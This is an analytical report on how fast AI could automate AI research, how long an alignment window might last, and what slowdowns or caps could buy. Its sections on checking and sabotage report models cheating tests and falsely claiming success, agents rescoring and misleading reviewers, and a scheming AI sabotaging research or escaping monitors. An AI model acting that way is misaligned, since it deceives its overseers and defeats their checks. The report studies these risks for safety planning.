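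The test leaves out a feedback loop through revenue: better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, and these improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues say this loop is already operating inside AI companies, even if its effect on the whole economy is small. The loop makes a lasting acceleration more likely than the product of 0.6 suggests, though building data centres takes longer than rewriting software.

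They find evidence on both sides. Surveys and benchmarks suggest that AI is getting better at finding improvements to algorithms, but shortages of electricity or capital could slow the growth in computing power, and politics and regulation could delay the use of AI in research. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR, two of them add that none of the reasons to expect an acceleration to fade has overwhelming evidence behind it.

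AI companies could settle much of the question of how much AI speeds up AI research by publishing more data. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast software efficiency is growing inside the companies, how the companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no data on how much computing power companies use to run AI for research.

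### Where AI is on the modelled curves

On Davidson's 2023 curve, the measured speed-up falls about two years before 100%-AI for the whole economy. At that point, software in his simulations is doubling 2.4 times as fast as it was eight years earlier, which matches the speed-up derived for software at Anthropic. The low end of METR's range (1.3 times) would put 100%-AI about four years away, and the high end (3 times) about 20 months away. In the model, full automation of AI research comes somewhat before 100%-AI.

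This comparison matches the rate of speed-up, not the level. Real software was already improving much faster than in the simulations, and AI is also speeding up chip design in the model by this stage. In Forethought's gradual variant, the direct boost rises in a straight line and reaches 2.4 after about one year, four years before full automation. The two curves differ because Davidson's gets much steeper near the end.

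The pace looks even higher compared with the early 2020s. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models. Almost all of METR's baseline period comes after that change, so multiplying the two accelerations gives a pace about 3.6 times that of 2022 and 2023, or 2.7 times with METR's figure for all developers. At those rates, even before AI has automated all AI research, what this report counts as three years of progress takes 10 to 13 months.

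That is surprisingly close to the simulation's median pace just after full automation. If software improves eight times as fast while the stock of chips stays fixed, overall progress is four times as fast as before. AI still does badly at inventing new methods, so the most likely explanation is that benchmark scores now rise faster than general ability, partly because developers train their models so heavily on tasks with checkable answers. But if the scores are a fair measure, the estimate of seven months is too long. If full automation only doubled the current pace at Anthropic, three years of progress would take about five months.

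Forecasters who give the recent acceleration a lot of weight expect full automation soon. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, forecast in its November 2026 update that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress substantially. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate slightly slower progress, with AI doing months-long research projects by mid-2028.

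For alignment problems that people can measure, the window had opened by 2026. If it lasts until AI research is fully automated, these comparisons suggest it will stay open for another one to four years from late 2026. The shorter half of that range seems more likely because the speed-up is still growing, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop this growth over the next year. The best reason to expect the longer half is the Epoch AI result, since people would still have to come up with new methods for some time if AI can't invent them.

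## How much alignment research could be done in the window?

If the window after full automation lasts seven months, the derived median, AI could do roughly as much alignment research in that time as the old human team would have done in five to ten years. This assumes that alignment research depends on experiments about as much as capabilities research does. If it depends mostly on thinking, AI could do 45 years' worth or more, but much of that work would be hard for people to check.

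In a 2025 talk at Anthropic (*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*), Carlsmith separates the question of whether AI can safely do alignment research from the question of whether it could then do enough of it. Nobody knows how much would be enough, but it is possible to estimate roughly how much could be done in the window.

### From months to years of research

The estimate starts with the length of the window, the number of AI researchers, their speed and the share of them working on alignment. It then needs discounts for duplicated work, scarce computing power and results that people can't rely on. The exponents in Forethought's model cover the duplication and the computing power:

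years of the old team's progress = T × (sN/H)^(αλ) × v^α × q

- T is the length of the window in years.
- N is the number of AI researchers the company runs, s is the share working on alignment, and H is the size of the human alignment team they replace.
- v is how many times faster than a person each AI thinks.
- λ is the penalty for duplicated work, and α is the weight of thinking in research, as opposed to computing power for experiments.
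- q is the share of the resulting progress that people can rely on after checking it.

The formula keeps the alignment team's computing power for experiments unchanged. Forethought uses α and λ for capabilities research, and its model has no equivalent of q. Applying the formula to alignment is therefore this report's own derivation, as are all the formula's results below.

### How many AI researchers a company could run

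Chan and colleagues estimate that a single developer could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. They divide the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the developer's models can generate in a day by the number needed to do a researcher's daily work. The chips OpenAI uses to run its models can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. This gives 20 million researchers, and the range allows for a factor of ten in either direction.

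The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would need about as much computation to run as today's systems. If it needed 100 times as much, the range would fall to between 20,000 and 2 million. The estimate also uses all the chips that now run the company's products, so the company would have to stop serving customers.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), which gives a median estimate of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Much of the uncertainty is about how many tokens equal a day of human work. A person thinking at around 380 words a minute would produce about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would equal 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on each software task that takes a person an hour, which implies 2.4 million to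 24 million workers. An older method, dividing the company's computing power by that of a human brain, gives about 100,000.

Nobody knows what share of these workers would do alignment research. AI companies say they would redirect AI labour to alignment and security, but none has committed to a figure, according to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is "use AI to make AI safe"*, the introduction to her 80,000 Hours interview.

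### A worked example

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 work on alignment. It replaces each researcher with 30 copies of an AI that thinks 30 times as fast, which is Forethought's definition of full automation. The alignment team now has 3,000 AI members, which together do as much thinking as 90,000 people. In seven months they do 52,500 researcher-years of work, which would have taken the old team 525 years.

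With Forethought's median exponents (α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6), the team's pace rises only about 15-fold, as it does for capabilities research. In seven months, it would make about as much progress as the old team would in nine years, rather than 525, because it has no more chips for experiments than before and, as Trammell points out, two copies of the same paper are worth no more than one.

The result depends heavily on how much alignment research relies on thinking:

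| Weight of thinking (α) | Speed-up | Old team's progress in seven months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 15 | 9 years |
| 0.8 | 78 | 45 years |
| 1 (no experiments) | 231 | 135 years |
| No discounts at all | 900 | 525 years |

A weight of 0.8 might suit a team that mostly works on theory and small experiments. Nobody has estimated either exponent for alignment research, so the table is more useful for seeing how much the exponents matter than for predicting how much research would get done.

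Nine years may be too high even if 0.5 is the right weight. With Forethought's median speed-up of 8, which accounts for the easy improvements weaker AI will already have made, seven months would equal a little under five years of research.

The example also ignores that, during the window, the AI researchers would become more numerous and more able, while ideas would get harder to find. Chan and colleagues calculate that even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply an automated workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. In Forethought's median case, the two changes nearly offset each other for capabilities research. They may not do so for alignment research, but there is no obvious reason to expect one effect to be much larger than the other.

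Running the AI researchers would probably not be the main constraint. The labour of 90,000 people is 4.5% of Chan and colleagues' lowest estimate, but 90% of the estimate based on the human brain. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each of their alignment agents, compared with $150 for a human researcher. At $4 an hour, 90,000 agents working around the clock for seven months would cost about $1.8 billion, which is small compared with the hundreds of billions the industry invests each year.

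In the first row of the table, chips for experiments would help more than additional AI researchers. Ten times as much computing power for experiments would make progress 3.2 times as fast, while ten times as many AI researchers would only double the pace. At a weight of 0.8, ten times as many researchers would instead triple the pace, and ten times as much computing power would raise it by about 60%.

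The penalty for duplicated work is also a guess. Chen and colleagues' agents tended to repeat each other. Almost all (98%) of the methods they proposed against flattery trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and 95% of those against power seeking used some form of preference training. But the scores kept rising, and the range of ideas the agents tried didn't correlate with how well they did.

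Sharing results seemed to matter more. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where five agents read about each other's attempts, the agents closed 17% of the gap to a perfect score on flattery instead of 23%. Each figure comes from a single run with five agents, far fewer than 3,000.

### Labour adds up, but thinking time doesn't

The 52,500 researcher-years in the example are spread across 3,000 AIs, each of which has 17.5 years to think (seven months at 30 times human speed). A problem that needs 25 years of continuous thought by one mind wouldn't fit into the window, even though 25 years is a tiny fraction of the total labour. For comparison, 18 years passed between the Michelson–Morley experiment, which contradicted the theory of the aether, and Einstein's special relativity.

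Trammell's limit on parallel work may therefore matter most for conceptual alignment research, if people need the right concepts before they can tell what to work on next.

This is a reason to prefer fast AI researchers to numerous ones. If the company in the example divided the same labour among 900 copies per person at human speed, progress would be only 7.7 times as fast, and seven months would yield four and a half years of progress. With one copy per person, thinking 900 times as fast, progress would be 30 times as fast, and seven months would yield 17.5 years of it. Chips limit how fast a model can run, so the second option is probably out of reach, but fewer, faster copies would still get more done.

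Waiting for experiments also uses up time, and faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, five agents together made about 150 attempts on each alignment failure in up to 48 hours, so each attempt took an agent about an hour and a half. At that rate, one agent could make more than 3,000 attempts in a row in seven months, each building on the last. If a failure only showed up after an AI had worked for three days, the agent could make about 70. Running many agents in parallel would multiply the total attempts but wouldn't increase how many could be made in a row.

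Human decisions can take up even more of the window. Suppose a line of research has ten steps, each needing a year of human thought. AIs thinking 30 times as fast would finish all ten in four months. If people took two weeks to review each step before the next began, the work would take more than eight months and run past the end of the window.

### Capabilities research speeds up too

A large amount of alignment research is less reassuring if capabilities research speeds up just as much. The seven-month window closes after three years' worth of AI progress, which equals six years of software progress at the old pace. If full automation speeds up alignment research and software research by the same factor, the alignment team also makes six years of progress at its old pace before the window closes, whether the factor is 5 or 50. With a larger factor, the team does more each month, but the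 window closes sooner.

By the same reasoning, a longer window may not allow much more research. In the case without a software intelligence explosion, the derived window was about 17 months, with software progress 3.3 times as fast as before. An alignment team sped up by the same factor would make as much progress in that window as it used to make in 4.7 years. That is slightly less than in the seven-month window, because growth in chips would account for more of the AI progress. But people would have ten more months to understand the results, which might matter more than the lost research.

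So the ratio between the two speed-ups matters more than the size of either one. If alignment research has a thinking weight of 0.8 and capabilities research has one of 0.5, alignment speeds up about five times as much as capabilities, and the team makes about as much progress as it would have made in 30 years at its old pace. If alignment speeds up only half as much as capabilities, the team makes three years' worth of progress.

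It is hard to say which is more likely. Alignment research seems to need less computing power, which favours a high ratio, but capabilities research has clearer measures of success and usually gets more money. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to keep pace in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, because AI speeds up both. Alignment research is also largely digital, but a company's decision to trust a new system is not, or at least should not be, a largely digital process.

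*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a plan in which every generation of AI needs aligning in turn, and the problem grows because more capable systems can be misaligned in new ways. The total would matter more than the ratio if alignment were instead a problem of fixed size. If solving it took five years of the old team's progress, six years' worth would be enough, however fast capabilities advanced.

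If each new generation is half a year of AI progress ahead of the last, six generations would fit into the window. With equal speed-ups, the alignment team could make about as much progress on each generation as it used to make in a year. That may be more than companies manage now, but people would have only about five weeks to decide whether each new generation was safe.

### People can't check it all

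Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people would delay the research if they checked everything the AIs did, but would give the AIs the power to take over if they didn't.

If the 100 human alignment researchers in the example did nothing but check the AIs' work for seven months, they would spend 58 person-years on it. Suppose checking research takes a twentieth as long as a person would have needed to do it. The team could then check only about 1,170 researcher-years of work, or 2% of the total. That equals about 12 years of the old team's labour, without discounting for duplicated work or scarce computing power.

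*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives several reasons why mistakes in AI-written research may be harder to catch than human ones:

- Developers train AI on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people don't notice.
- AI makes mistakes that no human would, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would give the test away to the model.
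- Agents will probably start to design their own measures of alignment. A flaw in one of these would spread to all the research that relied on it.
- An argument for the safety of a superintelligent system might use concepts that people can't follow at all.

Current models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. People can still catch most of this behaviour fairly easily, but it gets worse on harder tasks.

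A company might discover such an error only after releasing a misaligned system, so a wrong result can do more harm than no result. The formula can't represent this harm because q only reduces the amount of useful work.

### How much checking is necessary?

The arithmetic above is too pessimistic for research that can be scored reliably, because people don't have to read the failures. An automatic evaluation ranked Chen and colleagues' 1,601 methods, so a person would only need to look closely at the best few. The agents also had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing its result, which stopped them from inventing an explanation afterwards. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that it matched the paper.

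Carlsmith would automate experimental alignment research first, because he thinks people can evaluate it about as well as they can evaluate biology or physics. He would then use it to develop better ways of checking the rest of alignment research. For example, AIs could run thousands of experiments on methods such as debate, in which two AIs argue and a person judges, or on tools for reading what happens inside a model.

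He also points out that people judge research partly by its source, and trust a result more if they know the colleague who produced it is honest and careful. If experiments showed when an AI's good behaviour carries over to tasks that nobody can check, people could rely on some of its work without checking every piece.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* is less hopeful about this route. Splitting a hard judgement into smaller ones leaves some that experts still disagree about, such as how far experimental results from a small model apply to a much larger one. Somebody then has to combine the answers, and current methods for overseeing AI don't handle evidence that might all be wrong for the same reason. Training AI on easier tasks doesn't avoid the problem either, because checking whether the skill has carried over requires being able to judge the harder task.

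It does suggest a way to reduce the reading. An AI could periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what the research found. A second AI would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and its accuracy would show how much the studies had preserved. People would have far less to check, though a mistake that ran through the original research would probably carry over into the new studies.

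Carlsmith's argument seems right for experiments but too optimistic for conceptual work in a seven-month window, because people would need time to build better checks and test them before relying on them. The research that benefits most from extra thinking is also the hardest to check, which undermines the larger estimates in the worked example. If people could rely on only a fifth of the 45 years of progress, they would have nine years of it, the same as in the case where alignment depends heavily on experiments.

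### What if the AIs sabotage the work?

Deliberate sabotage is worse than honest error, because a misaligned AI would choose the mistakes that do the most damage and are the hardest to find. It could also hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith sees three ways to get useful research despite this risk:

- The first AIs able to do the research may not be scheming, especially if developers build them soon and with methods like today's. Some alignment work may not need AIs with long-term goals of their own.
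- Developers may be able to detect scheming or train it away.
- They could use AIs they don't trust, but only for work they can check very thoroughly, while blocking other routes to power.

He considers the last option very dangerous and would use it only until people had learned how to rule out scheming. This option also excludes most conceptual work, which reduces the amount of usable research.

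Chen and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how checking works when an AI merely cuts corners. Of the 39 attempts that their monitor confirmed as cheating, 26 scored the same model again in the hope of a luckier result, ten copied the format of a test into the training data, and eight tried to mislead the AI that reviewed proposals (some did more than one of these). Only rescoring ever got an attempt into the top three. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the monitor could read their reasoning. It might find much less evidence of cheating by an AI that was determined to sabotage the research.

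Researchers could measure part of this before full automation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes an exercise in which one team has an AI hide errors in a body of research and a second team, with AI help, tries to find them. The share of errors the second team missed would be a much better basis for estimating q than anything available now.

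## What would a deliberate slowdown or a spent lead buy?

A company could lengthen the alignment window after full automation from about seven months to 11 by moving half of its AI researchers, and half of its chips for experiments, from capabilities research to alignment. A company with a four-month lead could just about do this before its nearest rival caught up. Forethought doesn't give these figures or the other window lengths below, but they are calculated from its median assumptions, with people losing control after three years' worth of progress.

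The estimates so far assume that developers improve AI as fast as they can. Developers could instead pause at a chosen level of capability, move research effort to alignment, or cap the pace of improvement.

A pause is the easiest to model because it adds its own length to the window. If every developer stopped improving AI for six months just after full automation, and the stock of chips stayed the same, the window would grow from seven months to 13.

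The effect of a cap depends on how fast AI would have improved without it. Suppose a cap held overall progress to twice its pace in the early 2020s. Three years of progress would then take at least 18 months, whatever the returns to research effort (r). If r is 2.4, the window would otherwise last three months, so the cap would add 15 months. Without a software intelligence explosion, the window would last about 17 months even without a cap, so the cap would add only about a month. A cap could therefore protect against very fast progress while causing little delay if progress turns out to be slower.

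### Moving effort to alignment

In Forethought's model, the pace of research is proportional to (labour^α × computing power^(1−α))^λ, where α is 0.5 and λ is 0.6. Halving both labour and computing power slows capabilities research to 0.5^0.6, or 66%, of its former pace. Each doubling of software then takes 1.52 times as long, so the window also lasts 1.52 times as long.

| Moved from capabilities to alignment | Slowdown of capabilities | Window (months) | Speed-up of alignment | Old alignment team's progress (years) |
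| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Half of the AI labour | 1.2 | 9 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Half of the labour and computing power | 1.5 | 11 | 2.8 | 21 |
| 90% of the labour and computing power | 4 | 29 | 3.8 | 73 |

The last two columns assume that alignment starts with a tenth of the company's AI researchers and chips, that the same exponents apply to it, and that full automation by itself makes research eight times as fast. They don't subtract work that people can't check, so the usable amounts would be smaller.

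When the capabilities team loses half its resources, its pace falls by only a third, because many of the researchers it loses would have duplicated other people's work. The same diminishing returns limit the alignment team, which in the third row gets 5.5 times its former resources but works only 2.8 times as fast.

Once half the resources have been moved, moving more helps mostly by adding time. Moving 90% instead of half makes alignment research only about 35% faster, but makes the window more than two and a half times as long.

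When labour and computing power move together, the slowdown depends only on λ, which sets the penalty for duplicated work and whose value is a guess. Moving half of both would give a window of nine months if λ were 0.3. With λ at 1, meaning no penalty, the window would be twice its original length, or about 15 months.

### When is a month worth most?

A month of delay allows more alignment research once AI can do the research. If AI now speeds up alignment research as much as it seems to speed up software research at Anthropic, a month yields about as much progress as the human team would make in 2.4 months without AI. Just after full automation, a month would yield eight months' worth, so a delay then would allow over three times as much research as the same delay in late 2026.

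A delay near the end of the window looks even better in theory. By then the company might have 30 times as many AI researchers, each thinking twice as fast. With Forethought's exponents, together they would work nearly four times as fast as the researchers at the start, if ideas hadn't become harder to find. But a company that planned to stop there would have almost no room for error in estimating where the danger begins.

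*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), similarly finds that for many settings of his model, the best strategy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

The argument for waiting is weaker if people's time is the scarce resource. A regulator who needs three months to understand a new system will need three months whether or not AI researchers are also working. A pause before full automation would also give people time to prepare for what follows it.

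### How far would a lead go?

How long a company can slow down alone without losing its lead depends on how far behind its rivals are. Researchers have measured the gap between closed models, whose weights companies keep private, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, May 2026) estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This lag equals eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months.

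If a rival fully automates its research four months after the leader and then goes at full speed, it would make three years of progress by 11.3 months after the leader's full automation. A leader that had moved half of its labour and computing power to alignment would get there slightly sooner, after 11.1 months. If the leader had moved 90%, the rival would overtake it after a little more than five months.

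The leader could also spend the four months on a complete pause, with all its AI researchers and chips working on alignment, and then return to its original division of effort. Under the table's assumptions, this would produce about 15 years' worth of the old team's progress by the end of the window, compared with 21 years from moving half of those resources to alignment for the whole window. The pause produces less because a short burst of effort runs into diminishing returns more than steady work does. However, it would let people study a system that isn't changing.

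A lead of a few months becomes a much larger gap in capability during an intelligence explosion. In the median simulation, the leader makes as much progress in the first four months as it would in about a year and a half at the pace of the early 2020s, all before its rival has fully automated anything. If r is 2.4, the leader reaches the end of the window within those four months. But the leader can still delay only four months before the rival catches up, because the rival speeds up just as much once it reaches the same stage.

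The lead over the nearest rival is probably shorter than four months. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 159, 157 and 156, with overlapping margins of error. If eight points are worth four months, three points are worth about six weeks. That wouldn't quite pay for moving half of the AI labour, the cheapest option in the table. (Companies' unreleased models may be closer together or further apart.)

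A leader acting alone could extend the period of useful but controllable AI by a month or two, or four months at best. A longer extension requires rivals to slow down too.

### Triggers and speed limits

In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson proposed that companies pause when they see either of two warning signs, unless they already have certain protections in place. One sign is that AI has doubled the pace of software progress. The slides for the talk, *AI accelerating AI progress*, define this as making three years' worth of progress, at the 2020–2023 pace, in less than 18 months. Surveys and controlled trials would help show whether AI was the cause.

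The other sign is that AI can do a wide range of difficult AI research tasks by itself. Davidson expected a gradual acceleration, which the first sign should show, but he wanted a second in case one new model caused a sudden jump.

Anthropic had probably reached the doubling by autumn 2026. The earlier estimate, based on METR's assessment, is that AI had made the company's software progress about 2.4 times as fast, though the low end of METR's range would give only about 1.5.

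In Davidson's proposal, the protections matter more than the pause, because a company that has them doesn't need to pause. They include security strong enough to keep out a hostile state and measures to stop AI from sabotaging the development of its successors. A respected outside body would also have to approve high-stakes decisions, such as whether to improve AI very quickly.

The slides suggest that companies commit to using more than twice as much computing power to run AI on alignment as on capabilities. If capabilities research kept a third of the AI labour and all its chips for experiments, the window of useful but controllable AI would last about ten months. If it also kept only a third of those chips, the window would last 14 months.

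Davidson also wanted each company to state how fast it could safely improve its AI with its current safeguards. He had no firm view on the right limit, but he didn't think any company was ready for software progress at ten times the old pace. In the median simulation, software averages almost exactly that pace over the seven months, so by his standard the median case was too fast for companies as they were in 2023.

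Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare similar limits. One option they list is a limit on how much capabilities can increase within a given period, though they don't say how much. Companies might also have to show that they can monitor their automated research before continuing it, and might have to run some AI researchers on networks with no outside connection. Governments and data-centre operators would need a way to pause particular AI research workloads in an emergency.

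None of this works unless governments know what is happening inside the companies. Chan and colleagues suggest standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving and who supervises the systems. Independent evaluators could test models before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at nuclear plants. Governments could offer tax incentives, prizes or computing power to steer more effort towards alignment. Chan and colleagues also recommend emergency plans for a loss of control, and argue that governments must prepare these measures in advance because an explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

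The weak point of any cap is that compliance is hard to measure. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, so a regulator relying on it couldn't tell whether the company had broken a limit of twice that pace.

Limits on computing power are easier to check, but they go out of date quickly when software improves. Forethought points out that many proposals for regulating AI apply to systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Three years of progress is worth roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute, and if that all came from software, a developer could train a far more dangerous model without using any more computation. Regulators would have to track the companies' research and test their best internal models instead.

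### A ten-year slowdown

*AI 2040*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal for a long slowdown. In its Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, and according to Timewell gives it only a 3 to 15% chance of happening.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the agreement would work. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones, then move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. AI companies keep developing models there, under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same rate. Around the mid-2030s, the companies stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it to work on alignment until around 2040.

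Plan A combines a cap with a pause inside the alignment window, when the models suggest a month is most valuable. The researchers don't have to trust the AIs completely, because guards, monitoring and slow network connections should stop the AIs from escaping. *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that these measures would fail against a superintelligence.

The article discusses investing tens of billions of researcher-years in alignment. In the earlier example, the company's AIs did the thinking of 90,000 people, which came to about 50,000 researcher-years in seven months. Ten billion researcher-years over five years would take the labour of two billion people, over 20,000 times as many. With Forethought's exponents and no extra chips for experiments, a workforce that large would make research only about 20 times as fast. The longer time may therefore matter nearly as much as the larger workforce.

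The plan assumes that each side will cheat if it can. According to the plan, inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. By a rough calculation, a project with 1.5% of the chips of the company in Forethought's simulation would advance about 8% as fast, so three years of progress after full automation would take seven or eight years. It would also have to automate its research first, so a decade is plausible. But a 98.5% cut in chips slows the project only about 12-fold, because the diminishing returns that let a developer shift effort to alignment with little loss of speed also help anyone who cheats.

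The agreement might not last. *Introducing Plan A* notes that nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades before they lapsed, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. It also predicts that better chips and algorithms will eventually make dangerous AI possible on much smaller computers. It gives these as reasons to finish the work within a decade or two.

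### Would chips pile up during a pause?

If companies keep buying chips during a pause, AI progress will be faster when it resumes. Davidson's slides report that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company would double its chips during a six-month pause. It could then run twice as many AI researchers and experiments, which would make software progress 1.5 times as fast. Using the extra chips for training would also be worth about a quarter of a year's progress.

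Together, these effects would make the window close about four and a half months after the pause ends, instead of seven. The six-month pause would then lengthen the window by only about three months.

This is a good argument against pausing only the training of new models, but a weaker one against pausing altogether, because the six months come at the start, when the AI is least dangerous, and the additional chips can run alignment research in the meantime. Developers could also restart under a cap that limits the rate of improvement, whether it comes from software or chips. Plan A addresses the problem more directly by controlling the supply of chips.

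### Who decides who slows down?

A power to slow AI research could be misused to hold back competitors. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules might let a government slow every company except the one it favours. Independent auditors and rules that apply the same published test to everyone would make this harder. In Plan A, the ceiling rises for both countries at once and the resulting AIs are available worldwide, so neither country gains much by delaying the other.

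Oversight could also make companies less afraid of each other. Davidson notes that outsiders can roughly see how many chips a company will get, but not how fast its software is improving. So a careful company might race because it wrongly suspects a rival is about to surge ahead. If both needed permission from the same trusted body, each would have less reason to worry.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that if political leaders believed superintelligence was near and dangerous, they would take over the AI companies rather than just oversee them. That could make an international agreement easier to enforce, but it would concentrate power over AI in even fewer people.

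### The cost of waiting

A slowdown also delays any benefits AI would bring. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence cures ageing. Building it immediately would then raise the life expectancy of people alive today if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

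That compares acting now with never acting. When Bostrom's model lets safety improve over time, a delay is often worthwhile, though usually one of less than ten years. The best delay is short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

The slowdowns that a leader could afford easily pass this test. If the risk of catastrophe were 20%, a four-month delay would pay for itself in Bostrom's simple model by lowering that risk by less than one percentage point. A one-year delay would have to lower it to about 18%. A ten-year delay would be worth it only if the initial risk were above about 21%, even if waiting removed the risk completely. (These thresholds are derived from his life expectancies and assume a constant death rate.)

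Plan A's supporters would object to the last comparison because their slowdown leaves AI capable enough to cure diseases and speed up growth long before 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that its members are "not exactly de-growthers". If people got most of the medical benefits in the 2030s, a ten-year delay would cause far fewer deaths than Bostrom's model implies. His model also counts only people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations should accept longer delays, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

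Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A careful company that stopped alone for a year, for example, would probably lose its lead to a less careful one and have no say in what happened next.

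## What other upheavals could arrive before alignment is solved?

People could use AI to seize power before AI itself became too dangerous to control, so a coup could happen even in a short alignment window. Most new technologies would come later. If the window lasted seven months after full automation of AI research, AI would bring only about a year's worth of progress in other fields during that time. In three years, it could bring 20 to 100 years' worth. A longer window therefore gives people more time for alignment research but also more crises to handle at once.

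### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress within a decade, even without a software intelligence explosion. That decade begins when AI does as much research, across all fields, as the world's roughly ten million human researchers.

The argument depends on how fast the human and AI research workforces grow. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. For AI, MacAskill and Moorhouse combine the growth in computing power available for running AI, about 2.5-fold a year, with the fall in the cost of running an AI of a given ability, about tenfold a year. The price of a model at least as good as GPT-3.5, for example, fell 500-fold in less than three years. Together, these two trends would let companies run 25 times as many equally capable AI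 researchers each year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI research effort is growing 600 times as fast as human research effort, because they compare annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio, roughly 80, since AI research effort would double about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years. The argument would hold even if the ratio were somewhat lower than that.

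To work out how much research a century of progress takes, they apply the semi-endogenous growth model to the whole economy:

growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^0.75 × (level of technology)^−2.4

Because some research is duplicated, making progress ten times as fast takes an immediate 21.5-fold rise in research effort. Ideas also get harder to find ten times as quickly, so effort has to keep growing by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years, this growth multiplies effort by another 29. The total rise is about 600-fold, or roughly one doubling a year.

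Their conservative case assumes that training runs have stopped growing, there is no software feedback loop, and the other trends have slowed by about 30%. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this would bring more than 300 years' worth of progress. In their aggressive case, which includes a software feedback loop, effort keeps growing 25-fold a year.

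### What would slow the new technologies down?

Research takes more than thinking, since drug trials take time and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse test a case in which thinking has 70% of the weight in research and the physical inputs don't grow at all. They then raise the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold, which their conservative case still exceeds by a factor of 1,000. (In one passage they write "ten billion-fold" for the conservative case, but growing fivefold a year for ten years gives about ten million.) They don't calculate how much progress would result with physical inputs fixed, but their equation gives about 170 years' worth in the decade.

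MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a harsher case, which they credit to Trammell. It assumes that researchers do the easily divided work first, until progress mostly means waiting for one experiment after another. A ten-million-fold rise in effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast by the end of the decade. Progress over the ten years averages about seven times the old pace, which adds up to about 70 years of progress (derived from their formula). Even this estimate leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that, in this case, it is no longer clear that a decade would bring a century of progress.

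They still consider it more likely than not. AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the most informative experiments, and simulations could replace some experiments. They also note that the pace of progress is an average across fields, so fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for a standstill in medicine. This second argument is a weaker reason to expect upheaval, because a century of progress in mathematics would probably disrupt society much less than a century of progress in weapons.

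### Better chips and more chip factories

AI could also speed up its own development by improving the supply of chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops besides the one in software. In the first, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. In the second, AI and robots build and run the factories, and even mine the raw materials.

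| Feedback loop | Main delays | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 50% |
| Chip design | Months to refit factories, then many months to print a new stock of chips | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 90% |

These odds don't account for regulation or conflict, so the overall chances are lower. They rise down the table because, in physical production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. If the robots also improve their own design, output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials could reduce these gains, though in the past new methods have more than made up for scarcity.

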